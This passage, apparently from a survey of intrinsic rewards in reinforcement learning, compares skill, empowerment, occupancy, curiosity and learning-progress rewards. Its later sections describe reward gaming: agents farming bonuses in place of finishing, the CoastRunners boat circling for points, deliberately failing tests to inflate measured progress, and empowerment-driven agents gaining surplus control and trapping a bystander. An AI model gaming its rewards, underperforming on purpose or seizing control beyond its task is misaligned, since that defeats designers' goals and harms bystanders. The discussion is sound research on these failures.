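Lintunen and colleagues argue for the match separately for each of the two forms of skill use. VIC fits noticing an occasion to use a skill, because it learns which skills give the agent most control from a given starting state and chooses those more often. DIAYN fits noticing that a skill is in use, because its return is highest when the agent can perfectly infer which skill it is using. They admit that choosing skills at random, as DIAYN does, is not a very plausible model of a person, but they think DIAYN's results show that a motive to use skills can also drive skill learning.

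DIAYN also fits because it keeps rewarding a skill that the agent mastered long ago, as a reward for use should. *SCALAR* treats this property as a defect, because once the discriminator can separate the skills perfectly, the reward is at its maximum and can't push the agent to improve. It is a defect only if the designer wants the agent to develop its skills rather than just use them.

The match is weaker for *unimpeded* exercise, since the discriminator measures neither obstruction nor quality. Suppose four skills in the corridor end in cell 1, in cell 2, in cell 3 with the key in hand, and in cell 3 with the door open. If the lock jams, the last two end in the same state. Once the discriminator has adjusted, it gives each of them a probability of 0.5, and their reward falls from 1.39 to 0.69, which reflects the obstruction. But the fourth skill can earn 1.39 again with the door still jammed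 by dropping the key on the floor of cell 3, which no other skill does.

Good performance can even lower the reward. Two skills that both run straight ahead at full speed are hard to tell apart, so at least one has to run differently. Eysenbach and colleagues found that none of their simulated ant's skills ran straight forward, and they attribute its low scores on the standard task to its running in different patterns to keep the skills recognisable. An Aristotelian would not want good performance to lower the reward, since two musicians who play the same piece equally well are both exercising their capacity fully, even if a listener can't tell which one is playing.

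LSD and METRA make the skills more substantial but move the reward further from Aristotle's idea. Their rewards add up to the distance between the first state and the last, so the total depends on where the agent ends up, as in Aristotle's example of building a temple. Playing a tune or looking at something leaves a person roughly where they began, and would receive almost no reward. DIAYN rewards the agent at every moment of the activity, as Aristotle's account would suggest, but it gives just as much reward for holding a pose.

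## Reward for having an effect and keeping options open

DIAYN doesn't require the agent to change anything around it. In other formulas, Aristotle's "unimpeded" means control over what happens next. Some reward the agent for changing its surroundings, and others for having many possible futures or for making use of them.

### Paying for change

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward each action by how much it changes the agent's description of its surroundings. A neural network φ turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is

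$$r_t=\frac{\lVert\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the features before and after the action. *N* is the number of times the agent has been in the new state during the current episode, counting this visit.

Two other networks help train φ. One predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the other infers the action from the features before and after it. Neither trains φ to encode things the agent can't influence, such as a flickering light. The reward never trains φ. If it did, the agent could get more reward by pushing the features of neighbouring states apart, which would be a form of wireheading.

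Suppose that picking up the key in the corridor changes the features by 1. The agent earns 1 for the first pick-up, 0.71 for the second and 0.58 for the third, because each one leads back to the same state. A hundred pick-ups earn it 18.6 in total instead of 100. The total still grows without limit, but before long the agent earns more by going somewhere new.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel added this reward, RIDE, to the task reward in MiniGrid tasks whose layout changes every episode. Agents with the task reward alone learned none of the tasks. Agents with RIDE learned faster than agents with any of three established exploration rewards, and only they solved the hardest tasks, where the others had earned no task reward after 100 million frames of training. The advantage seems to depend on the changing layouts, though. When one of the mazes stayed the same in every episode, agents with two of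 the other exploration rewards solved it, and so did agents with the task reward alone.

RIDE also gives larger rewards for the kind of action a designer might want. In one set of mazes, its average reward was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for a step forward and 0.007 for a turn. Two of the other rewards tested, one for novelty and one for surprise, were about the same for all three actions. Without any task reward, RIDE's agents explored all the rooms of changing ten-room mazes, while agents trained with the other rewards got no further than the second, third or fourth room.

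Lintunen and colleagues match RIDE to effectance, the facet of competence in which an agent notices that its action caused a change. They note that the psychologist who used the term in 1959 required the change to be novel, which RIDE's visit count roughly captures. But the count resets each episode, so an agent earns as much for opening its thousandth door as for its first, which suits a reward for using an ability.

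The formula doesn't distinguish a good change from a bad one. Knocking over a shelf may change the features more than putting a cup away carefully. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest future work on distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact.

### Counting possible results

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures the changes an agent could make, whether or not it makes them. For *n* steps ahead it is

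$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s)$$

Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of *n* actions, chosen in advance, and the state they lead to. Engineers call this maximum a *channel capacity* because it is the most information a sender could get through a channel. Here the agent's actions are the message sent, and its later state is the signal received.

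*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), following an earlier result by Salge and colleagues, proves that in a world without randomness, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *n* steps. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, for example, these states are the cells it can reach in *n* moves.

| Place | States reachable in one step | Empowerment |
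|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Corridor | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Sealed cell | 1 | 0 bits |

The maximum matters in the corridor. An agent that picks its five actions with equal probability stays in place three times out of five, since two of the moves run into walls. Its actions and their results then share 1.37 bits of information. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to move left, move right and stay in place equally often. Within two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells on the open floor (3.70 bits) and 5 in the corridor (2.32 bits).

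Randomness can leave an agent with little empowerment even when many results are possible. If wind blows the agent from a square to any of five cells at random, whatever it does, its empowerment there is 0 because its actions don't affect where it lands. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) explains that influence the agent can't perceive doesn't count either, because the formula usually measures the result through the agent's sensors.

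Empowerment is a property of a state and the actions available there, so the agent can't raise it by behaving differently in the same state. If a designer uses empowerment as a reward, the agent is rewarded for reaching states where it is high.

### Estimating it when there are too many states

An agent with five actions can choose among 9,765,625 possible ten-step sequences. In small worlds with randomness, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the maximum. For larger worlds, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) lists several shortcuts, such as simulating a sample of the sequences or keeping only those that contribute most.

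Robots with continuous movements need a different approximation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the effect of the controls on the later state as linear, with some sensor noise. The capacity then has a known solution, in which the agent puts most of its limited control effort into the directions that change the result most. The designer also chooses which parts of the state count.

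Another approach trains a network *q* to guess which action led from one state to the next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives the reward

$$r=\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')-\log_2\pi(a\mid s)$$

where π is the agent's own policy. Take again the agent at the locked door without the key, choosing equally often among four actions of which only "left" changes anything. For each action, −log₂ π is 2 bits. The network recognises "left" with certainty, so that action earns 2. It can't tell the other three apart and gives each a probability of 1/3, so they earn 0.42. The average is 0.81 bits, which matches the mutual information.

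The true empowerment there is 1 bit, which the agent would reach by going left half the time. On average, this reward never exceeds the true value, and it can fall short because the network guesses badly or because the policy doesn't use its options evenly. (VIC uses the same kind of estimate, with whole skills in place of single actions.)

### Paying for variety

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should fill as much of its possible future as it can. They call this the *maximum occupancy principle*. Each step earns

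$$r_t=-\alpha\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\beta\ln p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first term rewards actions the agent seldom chooses in that state, and the second rewards results that seldom follow that action. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that chooses among five actions equally often earns ln 5, or 1.61, at every step, while an agent that always takes the same action earns nothing.

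On open ground with no dangers, the optimal policy is therefore a random walk. The agent acts more purposefully when a mistake could end its freedom to act. Suppose γ is 0.9, one action leads to a place where five actions are always available, and another leads to starvation. The first place has a value of 1.61/(1 − 0.9) = 16.1, and starvation has a value of 0. Under the optimal policy, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(γ × value of the next state), so the agent is about two million times as likely to take the safe action as the one that leads to starvation.

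Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulated worlds. In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, the agent used energy at every step and had to eat to keep moving. It went almost straight to food when its energy was low and otherwise wandered through all four rooms. An agent rewarded for eating survived just as long but spent most of its time near one source of food, even though it sometimes acted at random.

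Another agent, a mouse, shared a grid with a cat that tended to follow it. The mouse often teased the cat and led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The mouse circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. In a task with a pole attached to a moving cart, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, while the survival agent kept it nearly upright.

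Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed the policies for these small worlds numerically, so the results show which behaviour the reward favours, but not whether an agent would learn it. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to walk, jump and spin without a reward for any of these. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see the whole state. These agents also switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and what they believe about the world.

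### Having options and using them

An agent that always stands still on open floor earns 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment at every step, because empowerment rewards having options. It earns nothing under the occupancy reward, which an agent gets only by using those options.

The simulated agents differed accordingly. In the four rooms, agents that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, they held the pole upright, where small pushes make the most difference. The comparison is slightly unfair to empowerment because these agents only moved to the nearby state with the most empowerment, while the occupancy agents took their whole future into account.

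Training can also blur the distinction. Under Belikov's reward, an agent that always takes the same action in a state has −log₂ π = 0 and can't earn more than 0 there. An agent trained on that estimate has to vary its actions to earn more, even though true empowerment would reward it just for having options.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) combines the two ideas in one formula, in which β is the weight on unpredictable results. A negative β approximates empowerment because it penalises such results, while a positive β rewards them and can draw an agent towards places where it has no control. In one of the four rooms, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the agent jump to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room, but agents that gave more weight to the future spent less, since they couldn't reliably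 get food there.

Occupancy is closer than empowerment to Aristotle's idea that pleasure lies in using a capacity, but it rewards variety regardless of quality. Someone hitting piano keys at random earns the maximum reward, while a pianist who plays a difficult piece exactly as intended earns almost none because she chooses each note with near certainty.

### How far ahead to look

The designer has to choose how many steps ahead to measure empowerment, and this choice can change the agent's behaviour completely. Suppose that at each step in the corridor with the key, the agent earns a reward equal to the empowerment of its current state. The table gives the empowerment in bits.

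| Situation | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, key in cell 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.61 |
| Cell 2, key on the floor | 2.00 | 2.58 | 5.61 |
| Cell 3 with the key, door locked | 2.00 | 3.32 | 5.61 |
| Cell 3 with the key, door open | 2.00 | 3.46 | 5.21 |
| Cell 4 with the key, food eaten | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.64 |
| Goal (episode over) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking one step ahead, the agent can walk to cell 2 and stay there, because no state is worth more than 2 bits. Looking two steps ahead, it fetches the key, opens the door and then stands in front of it. With no limit on how far it looks ahead, it leaves the door locked, because it cannot close the door again and opening it would permanently give up the 12 states in which the door is locked. An optimal agent never goes to the goal at any of these horizons, because the goal is the only place where it has no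 options left.

Both horizon problems occur more generally. According to *Empowerment* (2013), a short horizon can miss something just beyond it that would completely change the agent's assessment of its states. A long horizon can give every state the same empowerment, as it does for the locked-door states in the last column. Empowerment is also the same in every state if the agent's sensors distinguish every sequence of actions. For example, an agent that perceives a log of all its actions can produce a different result with each sequence, so its empowerment is equally high everywhere.

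Occupancy agents also avoid commitments that leave them with nothing more to do. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this as an advantage, a kind of survival instinct, because death is a state with only one action left. But if the designer stops the agent when it finishes the task, success also leaves it with only one action, so the reward discourages success just as it discourages death.

Many worthwhile activities close off options. A builder who pours a foundation can't use that concrete elsewhere, and a surgeon who starts an operation shouldn't keep open the possibility of doing a different one. A designer can add a task reward large enough to outweigh the lost options, but then has to know how much reward the agent will lose by making each commitment.

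### More control than the task needs

The number of actions and the horizon determine the maximum empowerment, regardless of the task. With five actions and ten steps, the maximum is 10 × log₂ 5 ≈ 23.2 bits. Below that limit, more control always earns more reward. For example, an agent that can set any combination of *n* independent switches within its horizon can produce 2ⁿ different states, so its empowerment is *n* bits. Each switch adds one bit, so if there are twenty switches and the task requires only three, the agent still gains reward by taking control of the other seventeen.

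Task rewards can create a similar incentive. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites theoretical work by Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. But for an agent with a task reward, control is useful only as a means to that reward, and in the corridor the agent gives up all its options to reach the goal. An empowerment reward is given for control itself, so finishing the task gives the agent no reason to stop acquiring more control.

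The argument about switches follows from the formula, but it is little help in estimating how often trained agents would go that far. Evidence from training is more specific, and the clearest example involves control over other people.

### Whose options?

Some researchers propose rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own. An assistant usually has to guess what someone wants, and even a slightly wrong guess can cause harm. If it gives the person more options, it doesn't need to know which one they will choose. Yang and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) produced helpful assistants this way. They also report that Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) did so by rewarding a helper for the number of choices open to another agent. However, these experiments mostly involved one assistant and one person.

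Yang and colleagues added a second person, a bystander who pursues a separate reward while an assistant helps the user in a grid world. The two people don't compete, since both can stand on the goal at once and neither loses anything when the other gets there. Both are simulated by fixed route-planning programs. The assistant, trained with PPO, doesn't know their goals and receives a reward only for the user's options. Yang and colleagues tried four ways of measuring these options, including an estimate of empowerment and a count of the states the user could reach.

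In the first world, the user starts in a corner behind boxes that the assistant can push or pull. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where the box trapped the bystander. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved out of the way and left the box alone. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward gave it no reason to.

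Restricting the assistant to pushing boxes made it less helpful to the user but did not make it much less harmful to the bystander. In another world, the assistant had no body and could move any box or freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to freeze the bystander more often as training went on, although its reward included no term for the bystander. The bystander lost options in all four worlds and with all four measures.

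Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first world by moving the keys and goals. The assistant trained on empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. These numbers don't show how common the problem would be elsewhere, because all 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Yang and colleagues designed the worlds by hand and say the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time. Homes and hospitals have bottlenecks, including doorways, lifts and shared equipment.

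One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected this to help only partly, but it helped more than they predicted. In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost empowerment, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's reward fell significantly compared with an assistant that served the user alone.

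Whether that is a failure depends on whom the assistant should serve, which Yang and colleagues leave open. They also doubt that the remedy would work well with many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each one can do.

The occupancy principle can also lead an agent to give another creature more freedom. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent a pet that moved at random and a lever that opened or closed a fence around the pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1, because a pet with more room made the next state harder to predict. The agent values only the pet's unpredictability, although the researchers describe its behavior as a basic form of altruism. It would have no reason to let out a pet that always walked the same route.

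## Reward for improving or for learning something new

Intrinsic rewards for getting better at something or finding something new fade and eventually run out as an agent learns, unlike rewards for control and variety, which the agent can keep earning by using the same options.

Rewarding an agent for improving a capacity differs from rewarding it for exercising one. A pianist improves fastest in her first weeks with a piece, when she still plays it badly, and hardly improves once she plays it well, so a reward for improvement would be largest at the beginning. In Aristotle's terms, learning the piece is a process and playing it is an activity. He thought an activity was best, and most pleasant, when the faculty in use was in its best condition, as the pianist's is when she has learned to play the piece well.

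### Boredom in a playroom

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated agent in a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. They decided in advance that changes in light and sound were *salient*, or worth noticing. The first time a salient event happens, the agent starts learning a skill for producing it, along with a model that predicts whether the skill will bring it about. The reward for the event is

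$$r = \tau\,(1 - P)$$

where *P* is roughly the probability that the model gave the event, and τ sets the size of the reward. With τ = 1, an event that the model considered 20% likely earns 0.8, and one it considered 90% likely earns 0.1.

The agent therefore returns to surprising events. As repetition improves both the skill and the model, the reward shrinks and the agent tries something else. The agent kept flicking the light switch even after the reward had faded, because it needed the light to bring about harder events.

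The hardest event to produce was the monkey's cry, which requires darkness, music and a ringing bell and takes 14 actions. Chentanez and colleagues compared agents rewarded only for this event with agents that also received the intrinsic reward. On average over 100 runs, the agents with the intrinsic reward learned the task far more easily, since they had already learned to work the light, the music and the bell.

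Strictly speaking, this reward is for surprise, and growth is a side effect. Lintunen and colleagues note that the agent automatically adds a skill at each new salient event and earns no reward for adding it. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek also tried rewarding certain changes in the agent's models of its skills, which is closer to rewarding learning.

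### Surprise and novelty

Later systems dropped the list of salient events and rewarded surprise at any observation. A network *f* predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and the reward is the size of its error:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t)\rVert^2$$

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including many video games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents often did well by the games' own scores, which they never received as reward. This may be due as much to the design of the games as to curiosity, because designers usually show new things to players who do well.

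*Random network distillation* measures how unfamiliar an observation is without predicting what comes next (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018). One network has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of features. A second network learns to predict those features, and its error is the reward. The error shrinks for observations similar to those the second network has trained on and stays large for unusual ones.

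The most direct way to measure novelty is to count visits to each state. A typical bonus for the *N*th visit is 1/√*N*. RIDE uses the same divisor, but here the counts last for the whole of training, so the agent earns only about 0.03 for its thousandth door.

In a large world, almost no state occurs twice, so exact counts are of little use. A 2016 method by Bellemare and colleagues instead infers a *pseudo-count* from a model that predicts how likely each observation is. If one more occurrence of an observation raises its predicted probability a lot, the model must have been trained on it only a few times. For example, a rise from 0.20 to 0.27 corresponds to a count of about 2, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.201 corresponds to about 160.

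Belikov describes how an agent can keep earning the same novelty reward during training while it explores less and less. This can happen if the designer rescales novelty within each batch of episodes, because small differences between increasingly similar episodes then count as much as larger differences did earlier.

### The television and the blank wall

A reward for prediction error can keep an agent watching random static on a television, because the agent can't learn to predict the next screen. Researchers call this the *noisy television* problem, and "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" demonstrated that prediction-based reward has this limit in random settings.

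Suppose a model predicts one number, which is always 1 when the door opens, always 0 at a blank wall, and randomly 0 or 1 on the television. At first it predicts 0.5 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.25. After seeing the door open once, it predicts 0.6 there, which reduces the error to 0.16, an improvement of 0.09. Unlike this single number, a whole television screen has so many pixels that no picture ever repeats.

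| Reward for | Door, first time | Door, 100th time | Television, 100th time | Blank wall, 100th time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Novelty (1/√*N*) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Improvement in prediction | 0.09 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |

If a designer reverses the first reward and rewards an agent for accurate predictions instead, the agent does best by staying in front of the blank wall. Its prediction error there is 0 at every step, which is the lowest possible.

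*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tests a noisy television in MiniGrid. When the agent chose the idle action "done", random numbers replaced about half of its next observation. Agents rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer states when they could trigger this noise. A second group's network also estimated how much of the error was noise, and their reward was the error minus that estimate. The noisy action hardly affected these agents.

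Another common remedy is to predict only features related to the agent's actions, like those RIDE uses, which should exclude random noise such as TV static. Belikov calls this an easy workaround, but it is less reliable when the agent can change what the TV shows.

### Paying for improvement

The last row of the table is *learning progress*, which gives nothing for the television because watching it doesn't improve the model. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, turned this into a reward called Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM:

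$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \ln(\text{current model's squared error})$$

Here *g* is a second network that estimates the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the model would have made. The agent earns ln 2, or about 0.69, if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and 0 if it stays at 0.5. Hou and colleagues use an estimate of the old error because a direct comparison on one observation can be negative even when the model has learned something.

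The first experiment compared an image that never changes with one followed by a random handwritten digit. The LPM reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. The method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps and rewarded the two differently until then.

They then used a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could press a button that replaced its observation with random numbers.

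| Reward for | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Action-related features failed badly here, presumably because the agent's own action switches on the noise. Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but several methods explored more than LPM without noise. LPM's lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied by about 15 points. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM again did best with noise and came slightly behind another method without it. All of these comparisons come from LPM's developers,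 and the results conflict with the MiniGrid result on how well subtracting noise works.

*Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of rooms and keys in which random exploration almost never scores, was long the standard test for such rewards. Random network distillation set the record in 2018. Its developers believed it was the first method to beat the average human score without watching people play or reading the game's hidden state, and it occasionally finished the first level. LPM's agents later reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation in the same tests. This comparison shows how soon agents begin to score, but not how far they eventually get. The LPM agents' intrinsic reward faded until they entered an unfamiliar part of the game, then rose sharply.

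Learning progress also depends on what counts as learning. Each throw of a fair die resolves ln 6, or about 1.79, nats of uncertainty about which side is up. Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world would receive this reward at every throw, forever. If the agent were instead rewarded for improving its model of dice, the reward would soon fall to zero.

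### When the best policy learns too little

Metoyer's agents failed to find the best policy. With some curiosity rewards, finding the best policy is itself the problem.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent is told whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display switches off. In play mode, the display stays on and the agent can choose a digit and see it in a random colour, but it isn't told whether the alarm will ring. In both modes, the agent hears the alarm if it rings.

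Inspection is a better way to learn than play mode. It shows the agent how the display works, so the agent can simulate everything it would have seen in play mode. Without inspection, the agent can't reconstruct the answer, because the alarm might still ring however long it has been silent, and in the worst case the agent can only guess.

Several rewards nevertheless favour play:

- The count bonus favours it over any period of at least 64 steps, because the lively display produces a wider range of observations.
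- A reward for surprise favours it at every discount factor below 1, although the agent already knows exactly how random the colours are.
- Empowerment favours it because the agent controls the digit, which is worth 1 bit at each step when the display responds.

A reward for *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty about which world the agent is in, leads the agent to inspect if later rewards are discounted. Without discounting, inspecting and waiting forever earn the same reward. In Viteri and colleagues' example, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, which falls to zero on average whether it inspects or waits forever. They prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent considers each of them possible, such a tie occurs only when there is no real difference in exploration.

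These are proofs about optimal policies in an environment built to expose the problem, and Viteri and colleagues trained no agents in it. The proofs show that better training alone wouldn't fix these rewards, but they don't show how often realistic tasks resemble the alarm.

### Forgotten skills

Learning progress can also measure success at a skill instead of accuracy of prediction. In CURIOUS, a 2019 system by Colas and colleagues, a simulated robot arm learns several kinds of task with cubes. As Lintunen and colleagues describe it, the agent tests itself, records successes and failures, and tracks how its recent success rate is changing. It then chooses what to practise with probability

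$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where *N* is the number of kinds of task, *LP* is the change in success rate and ε reserves some practice for everything. The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. The table shows three skills from the corridor with ε = 0.1, and compares this rule with one that treats a fall as no progress.

| Skill | Earlier success | Recent success | Change | Practice if falls count as 0 | Practice in CURIOUS |
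|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 93% | 48% |
| Walking | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| Opening the door | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 3% | 48% |

Rewarding absolute change in success brings the agent back to the door while it is losing the skill, and gives the mastered skill almost no practice. But if success at the door falls to 0 and stays there, the change is also 0, so the formula gives a forgotten skill the same value as an impossible one.

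Other curricula avoid this by choosing tasks based on how much better the agent could do. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program generates tasks on which the agent falls well short of an estimate of the best possible performance. This gap would still be large for a forgotten skill and zero for an impossible task, but the best possible performance is hard to estimate.

An agent rewarded for the absolute change in its success rate could in principle collect reward by forgetting and relearning. This argument comes from the formula, not from an experiment. Suppose success at the door falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then recovers. The absolute changes add up to 0.6, and the agent can repeat the cycle. If the reward counted only gains, each cycle would still yield 0.3. The agent could also do this without forgetting anything, by failing some tests on purpose to lower its measured success.

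CURIOUS is less prone to this because it uses the absolute change only to divide practice among tasks. A cycle might still arise by accident if practising one skill damaged another, but the agent would have no incentive to prolong it. The danger arises when a designer trains the agent's task selector to maximise total absolute change.

Viteri and colleagues prove something similar about beliefs. In their example, an agent starts with 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four yes-or-no facts. It can learn all four facts at once, or only three of them, one at a time. The reward is the total absolute change in the worlds' probabilities. Learning everything at once earns 1.875, while each separate fact earns 1, so the agent earns 3 for learning less. A reward for information gain would be 4 bits for the complete answer and 3 for the partial one. The agents in this proof never forget anything,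 but the reward has the same fault, because it adds up the changes in belief along the way instead of measuring how much the agent has learned by the end.

Giving negative reward when the success rate falls removes the incentive to repeat the cycle at the door. The cycle then earns −0.3 + 0.3 = 0 without discounting, or −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.03 with γ = 0.9. An agent that starts with a success rate of 0.2 can earn at most 0.8 from that skill, however it learns.

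With that correction, however, learning progress is a satisfaction reward. If the need is defined as 1 minus the success rate, then the fall in need equals the rise in success, and the formula is the same as for hunger. The agent lacks competence, and the reward ends when practice has supplied it. An agent that already opens the door every time earns nothing for opening it again, although Aristotle thought the exercise of a capacity was at its best when the capacity was this well developed.

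Barto and Şimşek want the intrinsic reward to be temporary. An intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is trying to solve, so the agent may pursue that reward at the expense of the task. They argue that once the reward ends, the agent eventually returns to the task and keeps the skills it learned.

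## What happens when exercise and completion are both paid

Designers rarely use an exercise reward alone. They usually want a task done and add an intrinsic reward to help the agent learn it, so the agent trains on a sum:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

The coefficient λ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding this reward to the task reward biases the problem the designer wanted to solve. The policy that maximizes the sum may not perform best at the task.

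### When carrying on beats finishing

Suppose an agent is one step from its goal. Finishing pays 1 and ends the episode, while exercising a skill instead pays *b* per step, with λ already included. An agent that exercises forever and never finishes has a return of

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

This exceeds 1 when *b* is greater than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, an exercise reward of just over 0.01 per step is enough to stop the agent from finishing. If the goal is 50 steps away and the agent earns nothing on the way, 0.0062 is enough.

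An agent that exercises for *k* steps and then finishes gets

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k\left(1-\frac{b}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

| Exercise reward per step (γ = 0.99) | Finish now | Finish after 100 steps | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.63 | 2 |

Each step of delay lowers the agent's return when *b* is below the threshold and raises it when *b* is above. No value of *b* therefore makes it best to practise for a while and then finish.

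The threshold also depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the corridor agent is holding the key in front of the open door, two steps from the goal, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for each pick-up. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal is worth 0.9, and dropping and picking up the key forever is worth 0.47. At γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 0.99 and the loop 4.97. Designers raise γ so that agents will work towards distant goals, but this also makes endless farming more attractive.

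MiniGrid's reward for speed does little to prevent delay. Without discounting, each extra step in DoorKey reduces the completion reward by only 0.0014, so an exercise reward of 0.002 per step makes delay worthwhile. An agent that finishes at step 17 then gets 1.01 in total, whereas one that waits until the last of its 640 steps gets 1.38. The best policy still finishes, since even finishing at the last step adds 0.1, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would not notice the delay. With γ = 0.99, the exercise reward needed to make delay worthwhile rises back to about 0.01 per step.

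Metoyer trained agents in DoorKey with a constant bonus for each event, including repeats, set far above these thresholds. With advantage normalisation off, the agents farmed the bonus in all 20 seeds. They made about 297 pick-ups per episode, close to the maximum of 320 if each one also requires a drop. Their intrinsic return was 77 per episode, or about 0.12 per step, while solving the task gave a reward of less than 1. None of the agents with needs farmed in the same setting. Farming the constant bonus earned more reward than reaching the goal, whereas Metoyer's other farming agents, whose needs kept growing, lost reward by farming.

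### Boats, balls and dirt

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

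DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as an extra reward that changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. Better training would therefore not have helped. Dharna and colleagues add that the problem can't be identified from the reward function alone, because the agent probably wouldn't have circled forever on a track with no lagoon or a different arrangement of targets.

In an older story, designers rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known "bugs" in such extra rewards to rewards that are not potential-based. Loosely, this means that an agent can gain reward overall by going round in a loop.

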